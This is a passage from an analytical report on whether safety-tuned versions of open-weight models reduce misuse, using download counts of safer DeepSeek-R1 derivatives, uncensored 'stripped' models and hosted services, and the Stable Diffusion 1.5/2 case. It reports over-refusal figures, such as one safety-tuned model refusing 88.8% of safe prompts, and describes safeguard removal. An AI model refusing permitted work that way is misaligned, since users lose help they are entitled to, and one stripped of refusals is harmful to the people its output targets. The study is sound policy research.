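Running a large stripped model used to require expensive hardware or the skill to rent and configure it, but some companies now sell access to such models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, and found one uncensored model among 529. According to 10a Labs, another commercial service, Venice.ai, paid the creator of a popular family of stripped models to make one for it. Venice.ai charged $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models, so sending it several novels' worth of text cost less than a dollar.

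Another option became available in September 2026, when Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a model built on GLM-5.3, according to Gizmodo. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model only the month before. Customers can use Abliteration's service from a web browser or connect their own software to it, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company says it wants to help defenders by letting them reproduce what attackers do. It offers an optional moderation layer and was working on measures against violence, but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

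GLM-5.3 is much more capable than the models people run at home. Stokel-Walker reports that in tests by the AI company Anthropic, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after Anthropic's researchers had removed its safety restrictions. Those results are for Anthropic's modified version, and the hosted version could behave differently. But a person who wants a model that complies no longer has to settle for a small one, and only needs to know how to use a website.

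People who use a hosted model usually have to pay, and having to enter a card number might stop a teenager. The operator can also read their requests if it chooses to. A model on the user's own computer leaves no such record with anyone else, so people planning serious crimes may prefer to run one themselves. There are also free ways to reach a hosted model. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging app Telegram, some of which let people chat with a stripped model as they would with a friend.

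This development makes an aligned derivative less effective because it gives product users somewhere to go after a refusal. Determined actors could already get help elsewhere, but the worked example depends on product users giving up. If hosted services raised w among product users from 0.20 to 0.40, the number of prevented attempts would fall from about 95 to about 73. Nobody has published evidence of how many refused users move to such a service, and most of them have probably never heard of one.

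### Whether hosting sites could raise the cost

If Hugging Face, the main hosting site, removed models that have had their refusals stripped out, people whose requests other models refuse would have to search harder for one that complies. Stokel-Walker reports that the site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that has only lost its refusals does not clearly fall under that rule, since its maker may not have designed it for any of those purposes.

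Hugging Face has removed stripped models inconsistently. In early October 2026 it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive cyber operations. In November the same publisher still had other stripped models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that people could download after accepting some conditions. Other publishers were still advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

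Hugging Face's record on image generators is similar. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company had removed some tools for making deepfake pornography after press investigations in 2025. Many others remained in June 2026, and most of the users identified in the earlier investigation still had accounts. The European non-profit AI Forensics audited applications on Hugging Face that let visitors try a model in the browser. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that only 3% of them had any moderation of their output. The company's policy is clearer for images than for stripped language models. If it enforces a clear rule mainly when journalists complain, it seems unlikely to enforce a vague one more strictly.

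GitHub, which hosts the automated tool, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but not source code that someone could use to develop malware, according to The Irish Times. GitHub said it allows such code because it has educational value and helps the security community.

Even strict enforcement by Hugging Face would leave copies on sites it does not control. One account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that copies of those models still circulate.

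However, three accounts, including the one that disappeared, made 52% of all the copies, while at least 1,055 accounts made the originals. Action against a few busy copiers would therefore affect more of the supply than action against the same number of originators. The effect might not last, because one of the three accounts runs a partly automated system that takes requests from the public, and somebody else could presumably set up another.

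Removing stripped models could be worthwhile even if people could still get them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone is different. An extra half hour of searching might be enough to deter a casual user. If so, a hosting site that removed stripped models would lower w and make an aligned derivative more effective.

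Deleting models that have been stripped of their refusals would work best when the safer version is built from a base checkpoint, because most users it refuses could not use the base checkpoint instead. If the safer version is built from a weakly safeguarded chat model, users could still download that original model, which breaks no rule, even if the site deleted every stripped model it hosts.

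## How many people take up safety-tuned language models

Nobody has directly measured uptake (s in the formula). For language models, the nearest evidence is how often people download safer versions of DeepSeek-R1. Within three months of R1's release in January 2025, at least four groups had published versions trained to refuse harmful requests more often. On Hugging Face, people have downloaded these versions only a tiny fraction as often as the original.

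### Training R1 to refuse

Zhang and colleagues at three Chinese universities and the company RealAI designed RealSafe-R1 around the finding that R1 often noted the danger of a harmful request in its written reasoning but complied anyway. In one example, a user asks how to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1's reasoning mentions that this might be illegal, but its answer recommends encrypted messaging apps. The researchers concluded that R1 could already identify many risks and mainly needed to be told what to do about them.

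They used R1 to write the training data. They gave it harmful prompts from two public datasets, with an instruction to watch for legal and ethical risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly if it found an obvious one. They kept only the answers that contained an explicit refusal. This left 15,000 examples, 10,000 for plain harmful requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. Giving R1 detailed safety policies worked less well, because it sometimes reasoned that a request belonged in a more lenient category.

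The last step was a single pass of supervised fine-tuning on these examples. Zhang and colleagues applied it to five of DeepSeek's distilled models, which are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The five range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Because R1 had written the examples, they resembled the text the distilled models already produced, so Zhang and colleagues expected the training to do little damage to the models' reasoning.

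| Test | Original 7B | RealSafe 7B | Original 32B | RealSafe 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers to plain malicious prompts (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| The same after another model rewrote the prompts to get past refusals | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Full compliance with harmful prompts from real chats | 34.8% | 10.8% | 49.8% | 31.8% |
| Full compliance with safe prompts that look harmful | 90.0% | 9.6% | 94.0% | 79.2% |
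| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 93.7 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 47.9 | 49.3 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 34.3 | 30.7 | 53.0 | 52.4 |

The models largely kept their reasoning ability, and the main exception was programming in the smaller models. The models also became safer, but how much safer depends on the prompts. The test in the third row uses 254 harmful prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, so it is probably the closest of these tests to ordinary misuse. Its results imply a p − q of 0.24 for the 7B model and 0.18 for the 32B model, compared with 0.61 in the worked example.

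The fourth row shows that RealSafe's 7B model has a serious problem with mistaken refusals. It flatly refused 88.8% of the safe prompts, up from 8.4% for the original. Zhang and colleagues call the increase "slight", which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The prompts come from a test designed to provoke mistaken refusals, such as "How do I best execute a risky plan?", so the model would refuse far fewer everyday requests. But a firm that put it in a product would still get complaints. The 32B model refused only 18.8% of the safe prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mistaken refusals may come from a lack of harmless requests in the training data.

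### Four other safer versions

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the telecoms company China Unicom retrained the whole R1 family, including the full 671B model, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe. The roughly 50,000 training examples mixed safety instructions with reasoning problems to protect the models' abilities. On a Chinese benchmark, the average refusal rate for risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, and harmful answers fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. (The paper's text gives the gain in refusals as 18.39%, apparently a slip, since its averages differ by 8.39 points.) Programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while changes in science scores ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 5.0.

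"Safe" is partly a political term here. The full R1 model improved most at recognising content that incites separatism, where its accuracy rose by 72 points. A deployer outside China might not count that as a safety improvement.

UCSC-VLAA, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used much less data. The download page for one of its models, *STAR1-R1-Distill-7B*, describes STAR-1, a safety dataset of about 1,000 examples that the group used to fine-tune distilled R1 models of five sizes. The group also published 915 harmless examples, presumably to limit mistaken refusals. The page gives no safety or reasoning scores, so a deployer can't tell from it how the training affected either.

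Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products, was the quickest, releasing an aligned version of the 8B model on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out. The company generated 51,000 prompts covering more than 1,500 kinds of harm and trained the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Enkrypt AI (2025) reports that this cut the risk of harmful information, such as help with planning crimes, by 99% and overall risk by 47%. According to Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-ENK-Aligned*, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 44.7 to 46.4. All these results come from the company's own tests, and in the announcement it also recommends adding its own filtering product.

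Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, is the most interesting for uptake because it gives users something the original lacks. Microsoft retrained the full 671B model on 110,000 safety examples and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where people had reported bias. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the retrained model answers 99.3% of a sample of questions that R1 had blocked, many of them politically sensitive in China. Microsoft also says the model produces less harmful content than R1 on 320 HarmBench requests and reasons about as well. These too are the publisher's own claims. If they hold up, users who disliked R1's political censorship had a reason to switch even if they didn't want more refusals.

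### How many downloads each version had

Hugging Face shows how many times people downloaded a model in the previous month. The counts below are from different dates because no single date has figures for every model.

The recent counts for the safer versions come from the model pages and from *STAR-1*, UCSC-VLAA's list of its models. The counts for the originals come from DeepSeek's list *DeepSeek-R1*, dev.co's third-party directory page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, and the collection *Generative-AIs* by Hugging Face user nmhp16. The counts for the stripped models come from the pages for huihui-ai's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-abliterated-v2* and *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-abliterated*, QuantFactory's compressed 14B copy, and Webby's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-Uncensored-Q6_K-GGUF*.

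| Size | Original | Aligned derivatives | Stripped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2.58 million (late 2025) | STAR-1: 118 (July 2026) | no count |
| 7B | 304,400 (July 2026) | RealSafe-R1: 349 (August 2026); STAR-1: 167 (July 2026) | 518 (February 2025) |
| 8B | 1.01 million (late 2025) | STAR-1: 92 (July 2026); RealSafe-R1: 23 (April 2025); Enkrypt: 3 (May 2026) | 180 (May 2026) |
| 14B | 171,000 (late 2025) | STAR-1: 14 (July 2026); RealSafe-R1: 13 (April 2025) | 59,210, compressed (February 2025) |
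| 32B | 2.47 million (late 2025) | STAR-1: 8 (July 2026) | 349,296, compressed (March 2025) |
| 671B | 7.74 million (August 2026) | MAI-DS-R1: 526 (August 2026) | no count |

The 7B row is the fairest comparison of safer versions with an original because its download counts are only about a month apart. The original had 304,400 downloads, and the two aligned derivatives together had 516, about 0.17% of the total. R1 had roughly 14,700 downloads for every download of MAI-DS-R1.

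In the worked example, an uptake of 0.17% in every group would prevent about 0.6 of the 800 assisted attempts, or less than 0.1%, compared with 12% under the invented figures. Uptake among misusers is probably lower than 0.17%.

The counts of 23 and 13 on the early pages for RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* and *RealSafe-R1-14B* are weak evidence about lasting interest, because both models were only days old. The 7B model had 10 downloads about ten days after release, according to RealAI, and 349 a month by August 2026, according to RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-7B*. The other sizes may have grown in the same way. But even after a 35-fold rise, the 7B model had only about one download for every 870 of the original.

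The stripped versions were downloaded much more in early 2025, but mostly as compressed copies. By 2026, the uncompressed stripped 8B model had only about twice as many monthly downloads as the STAR-1 version. On Ollama, a family of stripped R1 models had been downloaded 691,600 times by June 2026, according to huihui_ai's *deepseek-r1-abliterated* page. The ordinary family had already reached 69 million downloads by about late 2025, according to Ollama's *DeepSeek-R1* page. So most people who ran R1 at home didn't seek out a stripped version either, and took the model listed under the name they knew.

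### What the counts leave out

Repeat downloads seem to greatly inflate the figures for R1. Its monthly download count was 6.91 million in June 2026, according to zerosleep's *deepseek*, and 9.24 million in July, according to KoolKatC's *AI Models*, before falling to 7.74 million in August. The number of people using an eighteen-month-old model is unlikely to have risen by a third in one month and then fallen by a sixth. The model is also far too large for an ordinary computer, since even Ollama's compressed version takes up 404 gigabytes. Much of the count probably comes from automated systems that fetch some or all of the files each time they start.

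If automated downloads inflate the original's count more than the derivatives' counts, the true share of people using a safer version is higher than 0.17%. But small counts can be misleading too. An account called ljsysfurry posted an unmodified backup of the 7B original, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*. The backup had 63 downloads in a month in August 2026, though few people had any reason to choose it over DeepSeek's own copy. Some of the 167 downloads of the STAR-1 version may not reflect real use either.

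The largest gap in the download counts is hosted use. In April, GitHub (2025) announced that programmers could try MAI-DS-R1 for free on its website or connect their own software to the model. Microsoft also lists the model in the catalogue of its cloud service, Azure. MAI-DS-R1 might therefore have had far more users than its 526 downloads suggest, but GitHub's announcement gives no usage figures.

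Many people also use the original through hosted services, so uncounted use does not necessarily raise the safer versions' share. For uptake of the 7B derivatives to reach even 1%, their counts would have to understate real use about six times as much as the original's count does. A single large app built on one of them could account for that difference, but such an app is less likely to have adopted a small research model than Microsoft's model, which was on a major cloud service.

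Downloads of repackaged copies are counted separately or not at all. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1-FP8*, a smaller version of the same model, has its own page. LM Studio, another program for running models at home, has a page for the 7B original, *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-7b*, which had a further 16,400 downloads. Hugging Face does not track downloads for some pages, including one for a version of *DeepSeek-R1* optimised for AMD's hardware. Including all the copies would probably raise the totals for the original and the stripped versions more than for the safety-tuned ones, because volunteers have repackaged them more often.

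Download counts overstate the safer versions' effect on misuse, because some downloads are for research and don't put a safer model in front of the public. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, ran SafeChain, another group's safer version of R1, to compare it with their own. STAR-1's training dataset had 132 downloads in the same month that the 7B model had 167. Only people who train or study models have much use for the dataset, so researchers may account for a good part of the model's downloads too.

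### Why uptake has been low

Lost capability is a weak explanation for the safer models' lower downloads. Most publishers that report scores found small changes in reasoning, and Enkrypt reported a slight gain. Programming got worse in several of the smaller models, which might put off some developers. But huihui-ai calls its R1 models with safeguards removed "crude, proof-of-concept" work, and people downloaded them more than the safer versions in early 2025. Most people also decide whether to download a model before they know how well it performs.

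Over-refusal can't explain why so few people downloaded RealSafe-R1-7B in the first place. The model's page lists a 99.78% refusal rate for plain malicious requests but no figures for safe ones, so readers wouldn't find out about the mistaken refusals until they tried the model. But over-refusal may explain why those who downloaded it gave others little reason to do the same.

SafeChain had the opposite weakness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 8B SafeChain model complied fully with 97.6% of safe prompts, more than the original's 90.8%. But it also complied fully with 63.5% of unsafe prompts, only slightly less than the original's 66.0%, and its score on a hard mathematics competition fell from 50.6 to 40.5. A publisher that wants to avoid mistaken refusals may have to accept a model that refuses fewer unsafe prompts.

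Late release doesn't explain much either, at least not for Enkrypt, whose model came out early but had only 90 downloads three weeks later, according to a February 2025 Hugging Face page. At the start of March, the 8B original had 1.32 million monthly downloads, according to DeepSeek's Hugging Face collection. A compressed stripped version of the 32B model came out at about the same time as Enkrypt's and had 41,100 downloads within roughly a week, according to Hugging Face. RealSafe-R1, STAR-1 and MAI-DS-R1 came out between March and April, when many deployers had presumably already chosen a model, so lateness may have hurt them more.

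An unknown publisher is a better explanation for the low download counts, but it is incomplete. DeepSeek had 45,600 followers on Hugging Face in March 2025, while RealAI had six in February 2026, when its *RealSafe-R1-8B* still had no likes. The unmodified copy of DeepSeek's model performed exactly as well as the original and refused nothing extra, yet it had 63 downloads, about one for every 4,800 of DeepSeek's. Nearly everyone goes to the original publisher's page, so a little-known derivative would have few downloads even if its training had no drawbacks.

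A well-known publisher, though, is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to get many downloads. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 had few, while the stripped model with 349,296 downloads came from Andrew Webby of the small role-play app RolePlai, who compressed models when his graphics cards were idle.

The format of the files seems to matter more. In February 2025, a compressed copy of the stripped 32B model had 332,000 monthly downloads, while the uncompressed version had 5,130, according to Hugging Face. Neither version refuses much, so demand for uncensored models can't explain the gap. A burst of automated downloads may explain part of it, because the compressed copy had fallen to 50,700 monthly downloads by early April, according to another Hugging Face page. Even then, it had almost nine times the 5,760 downloads that Hugging Face reported for the uncompressed version in March.

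Most people need a compressed copy to run a model on a home computer. The early page for RealSafe's 8B model listed none, and the pages for its 14B model and Enkrypt's model listed one each. The stripped versions would have been much easier to install at home. Low demand may partly explain the missing copies, since volunteers may have ignored the safer models because nobody was asking for them. But compressing a model takes little effort compared with training it, and publishers can do it themselves.

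Companies also rarely host safer versions. No company offered RealSafe's 8B or 14B model through Hugging Face in April 2025, or Enkrypt's model in May 2026. Featherless does host a different safety-tuned version of the 8B model (*DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-SP*, 2025), and MAI-DS-R1 was available on two Microsoft-owned services. Without usage figures, it is impossible to judge whether hosting increased use of these models.

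Newer models explain some of the decline since 2025. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 71.5 to 81.0, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. An aligned derivative of the first R1 does not get that improvement unless someone repeats the alignment training on the new model. In June 2026, Microsoft also introduced its own reasoning model, which it says it built without training on other laboratories' models (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026).

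Downloads fell for both stripped and aligned versions. According to Hugging Face, monthly downloads of the stripped 8B model fell 96%, from 4,430 in March 2025 to 180 in May 2026, while those of Enkrypt's aligned model fell 97%, from 90 to 3. Downloads of the 7B original fell by about three quarters between late 2025 and July 2026. But replacement by newer models can't explain why Enkrypt's model had only 90 downloads in its first three weeks, when R1 was new and widely discussed.

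Some deployers get a content filter from the platform they use. According to Microsoft's page for the updated R1, its platform filters prompts and answers by default, so a firm that uses R1 there may see little point in switching to a safety-tuned version.

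## What happened when Stable Diffusion 2 was released beside version 1.5

Image generators offer a longer record on this question than the safer versions of R1. In November 2022 the London start-up Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that produces pictures from written descriptions. The company had filtered sexual content out of the training data. Version 1.5, which the New York company Runway had published with little or no such filtering, stayed online. Many people kept using it, including people who made illegal images with it.

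Stable Diffusion 2 is only loosely comparable to an aligned derivative of version 1.5. According to *EVALALIGN* (2024), a study that compares image generators, Stability AI trained the base of version 2 from scratch rather than fine-tuning 1.5. The training-data filter limited what the model learned, much as *Deep Ignorance* proposes for language models, so a user who asks for something it never learned gets a poor or tamer picture rather than a refusal.

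### What the filter removed

The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion images and captions compiled by the non-profit LAION. LAION also supplies a classifier that scores images from 0 to 1 by how likely they are to be unsafe. For version 2.0, Stability AI kept only images that scored below 0.1. If the score is read as a probability, the company removed even images that scored 0.15, which had an estimated 85% chance of being harmless.

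Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the filter was meant to protect against child abuse, not to censor adult images as such, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. But its strict threshold also removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Buildings, wildlife and landscapes came out better than before.

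The company changed other things at the same time. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a higher maximum resolution and a new text encoder, which turns the user's words into numbers that guide the picture. Version 1.5 used an encoder from OpenAI, while version 2 used one that LAION developed. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, called the result "a very different model" and noted that many old prompting tricks no longer worked.

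The best-known trick was to add to a prompt the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose style users liked to copy. When this stopped working, some users assumed that Stability AI had deleted his pictures from the training data. Mostaque denied this and said that OpenAI's encoder had learned from many images of artists and celebrities, while LAION's had not. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) likewise attributes the trouble with artists and celebrities to the encoder, and only the loss of sexual content to the filter.

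### The backlash and version 2.1

Whiddington reports in *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* that users complained of censorship on Reddit and in Stability AI's own chat channels. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for image models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that anyone who wanted sexual content could fine-tune it back in, and compared the model to a pizza base that others could top as they liked. One Reddit user was happy with this because they expected Stability AI to have fewer legal problems and the community to add back whatever it wanted.

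Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, weeks after 2.0. According to *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026), the company trained 2.0 for another 210,000 steps and relaxed the safety filter's threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, so that the filter removed an image only if the classifier was almost certain it was unsafe. Stability AI said that the new filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, and that the model drew people better and responded to many of the old prompts again.

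Like the mistaken refusals of RealSafe-R1's 7B model, the strict filter made the product worse for people who wanted nothing harmful. Stability AI heard about it immediately because it had a large, vocal user base.

### How much safer the pictures were

*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) compared the versions on more than 4,700 prompts that real users had written and that were unusually likely to produce inappropriate images. The researchers generated ten images for each prompt and checked them with two automated classifiers. On the sexual prompts, the classifiers flagged 29% of the images from version 1.5, 23% from 2.0 and 22% from 2.1. The researchers concluded that filtering had reduced such content only slightly.

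Taken at face value, these figures mean that version 2.0 would have prevented about a fifth of the flagged images even if everyone had switched to it permanently. They probably understate the filter's effect on deliberate misuse, though. One of the classifiers tends to flag harmless pictures, which makes the versions look more alike. The test also partly measures accidents, because prompts that mention nothing sexual can produce sexual images. Someone deliberately trying to make pornography may have noticed a bigger difference. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that newer versions made harmful content much harder to create.

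Version 2.1 did no worse than 2.0 on this test, although its filter was far looser. 2.0's strict threshold therefore seems to have brought little benefit for the trouble it caused, at least with prompts like these.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) had meanwhile introduced another way to make Stable Diffusion safer. The method needs no retraining and steers the picture away from unwanted content while the model is generating it.

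A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture is left. At each step it estimates what noise to remove. It normally makes one estimate that ignores the user's prompt and another that takes the prompt into account, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture moves towards the prompt. Safety steering adds a third estimate, which uses a written description of the content to avoid, and pushes the picture away from that. In simplified form:

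**noise to remove = u + g × (c − u) − h × (d − u)**

Here u is the estimate without any text, c is the estimate with the user's prompt, and d is the estimate with the description of unwanted content. The numbers g and h set how strongly the prompt and that description affect the result. When h is zero, the formula describes the ordinary model.

The best comparison with data filtering comes from Brack and colleagues. They tested SEGA, a method closely related to Safe Latent Diffusion, and tuned it to change images about as much as Safe Latent Diffusion's "strong" setting does. They also tested negative prompts, a cruder method that replaces u with d in the ordinary formula. The table shows the share of images from the sexual prompts that the classifiers flagged.

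| Version | No steering | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (unfiltered) | 29% | 8% | 5% |
| 2.0 (strict filter) | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| 2.1 (loose filter) | 22% | 5% | 3% |

Steering version 1.5 reduced flagged images by about 83%, while switching to version 2.0 reduced them by about 21%. Across all categories, including violence and self-harm, the steering method SEGA cut version 1.5's share of flagged images from 38% to 11%. Brack and colleagues argue that a model is easier to steer away from unwanted content if it has learned what that content looks like, which is a reason not to rely on filtering alone. However, the filtered versions also responded well to steering, and version 2.1 with SEGA had the lowest share of flagged images of the three versions.

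Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn steering off by setting h to zero, so it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse there. Steering suits deployers whose users cannot change the settings.

There is little evidence of how many deployers used Safe Latent Diffusion. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, the developer of a Twitter bot wanted a safety checker for version 2.0. The developer had seen a ready-made "Safe Stable Diffusion" pipeline, but it appeared to use a different base model. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how deployers who want a safer variant may not be able to use it with the version they have chosen.

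### Which version people went on using

Likes on Hugging Face give a rough comparison of the versions. In July 2024, Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had 11,100 likes and Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* page had 3,790, about a third as many. Stability AI's page for version 2.0, *stable-diffusion-2*, had 1,910 in September 2025. Likes accumulate over the years and don't measure use. Still, version 2.1 evidently found an audience, which the safety-tuned versions of R1 barely did.

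Downloads from early 2025 suggest that version 1.5 was by then more widely used than 2.0 or 2.1. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, more than two years after 2.0 came out. The two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion were 1.5 and XL, a later and larger model, with 5 million monthly downloads between them. By November 2025, the official pages for 2.0 and 2.1 were no longer accessible, according to *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum.

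XL's nearly 2 million downloads a month make it harder to blame the filter for version 2's lack of success. In December 2023, when XL was already out, Stability AI said that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion. If that is right, a filtered model could attract a great many users when it was good enough. XL was certainly a bigger upgrade than version 2. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) lists 2.6 billion parameters for its main component, compared with 865 million for version 2.1 and 860 million for 1.5. However, the company did not disclose XL's training data, so its filter may have been looser than version 2.0's.

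Version 1.5 also stayed in use because people had built fine-tunes and applications on it. The popular fine-tunes that Brack and colleagues tested in 2023 were built on the version 1 series. One of them, made specifically for sexualised pictures, produced flagged images for 44% of sexual prompts. O'Brien and Hadero describe the old version as still built into other applications and tools. An artist with a favourite fine-tune, or a firm with a working product, would have had to give it up or rebuild it to move to version 2.

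### The models that offenders used

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published the most influential findings on version 1.5 in December 2023. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for known images of child sexual abuse and found hundreds, along with many suspected ones that outside organisations then verified. Thiel called version 1.5 "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery" and attributed its popularity to users' dissatisfaction with the later, more heavily filtered versions.

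Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on 1.5 unless they had proper safeguards. According to a Forbes article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, other versions could also produce some explicit imagery, but 1.5 was the most problematic. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection doubted that withdrawal could undo the release. He told O'Brien and Hadero that "we can't take that back" because many people already had the model on their own computers.

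Thiel's finding about popularity covers explicit images in general, most of which may be legal. A case study of the child-protection organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), covers offenders specifically. It found that models based on 1.5 were still the most popular means of producing abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to them, even though versions 2.0 and 2.1 had been freely available for two years. Apparently very few people in these communities had adopted the safer versions, as the sceptics would predict.

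Runway removed 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. Days earlier, a researcher had asked the company why the model was still public, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

Copies soon replaced the original. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page, for example, offers a file identical to the one Runway uploaded, and says it is there for technical reasons such as testing old models. The 3 million monthly downloads that Hawkins and colleagues report date from after the removal. The model therefore remained very easy to find, but there is no comparable count from before August 2024 to show whether downloads fell.

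Research from 2025 gives reason to doubt that filters or the availability of old versions determine how much misuse occurs. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. The number of new ones rose faster after August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer family of image models. People who misuse image generators evidently move on from Stable Diffusion when a better model appears. Cretu and colleagues (2025) tested the other kind of filter, which removes pictures of children from the training data, and found that it gave only limited protection.

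### What carries over to language models

Version 2.0 differed from 1.5 in its filter, its encoder, how it drew people and how it responded to familiar prompts. Any of these differences could have kept users on 1.5, and the existing fine-tunes and tools would have kept them there even if 2.0 had been better in every way. Thiel's explanation that users disliked the filtered versions is plausible, but it leaves unclear whether they objected to the missing sexual content or the badly drawn people. A model identical to 1.5 except for the filter would have been a better test, but nobody released one.

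The publisher of a safer language model can avoid some of these problems by fine-tuning the original. The fine-tuned model keeps the same file format and usually responds to the same prompts, so tools that work with the original should mostly work with it too. But Stability AI was a famous company releasing the official next version, an advantage few publishers of aligned derivatives have.

The case also provides almost no evidence about product users, who accounted for nearly all the prevented misuse in the worked example. Stability AI said it would add version 2.0 to its own image service, DreamStudio, within days. DreamStudio customers may have made fewer harmful images as a result, but the evidence about offenders and downloads would not show this.

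Image misuse also differs from text misuse in ways that probably made version 1.5 harder to displace. Many adults want legal pornography, and their demand supports a large supply of unfiltered models that offenders can use too. Some people also want uncensored text, for instance for role-play, but hardly any lawful use requires a chatbot that will write phishing emails. An abusive image is harmful as soon as it exists, while a phishing email still has to deceive someone, so counting the attempts a model assisted gives a better estimate of the number of harms for images than for text.

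## Which misusers a safer version would stop

A safer version has the best chance of stopping product users, who don't choose the model themselves. It has some chance of stopping casual misusers, who choose their own model but won't work hard to get an answer, and almost no chance of stopping determined actors.

Nobody seems to have measured uptake or return for any of these groups, so the ranges below are rough judgements from indirect evidence. The top figure for uptake among product users depends on at least one large product or platform switching to the derivative.

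| Group | Uptake (s) | Return (w) | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product users | 0.1% to 20% | 20% to 50% | Downloads of safer R1 versions; which models deployers run |
| Casual misusers | 0.1% to 2% | 40% to 90% | Use of ready-made chatbots that get round refusals |
| Determined actors | 0% to 1% | 90% to 100% | Models behind criminal services |

If the attempts and compliance rates are those in the earlier worked example, a safer version would prevent about 61 of 800 assisted attempts (7.6%) under the most favourable of these figures, and about 0.2 (0.03%) under the least favourable. Product users account for 59 of the 61 prevented attempts, so the result depends mostly on what deployers do.

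### People who never chose the model

People who use a model through an app usually can't see or change which model answers them, so when a deployer switches to a safer version, the change applies to every user at once. If the safer version refuses a request, the user can reword it, lie about its purpose, give up, or leave the app. Unless the app offers a choice of models, they can return to the original only by leaving.

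How much this restricts people depends on how easily they can switch to another chatbot. A pupil using a homework app on a school laptop may have no other chatbot available, while an adult at home can open one in another tab. But the adult has to guess that a different product would answer, and may well try a famous chatbot that also refuses. The estimate for return is therefore only 20% to 50%, though no study supports those limits.

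Some deployers hide which model they use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. The service ran two openly available models under the labels "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", and the researchers had to read users' discussions to identify them.

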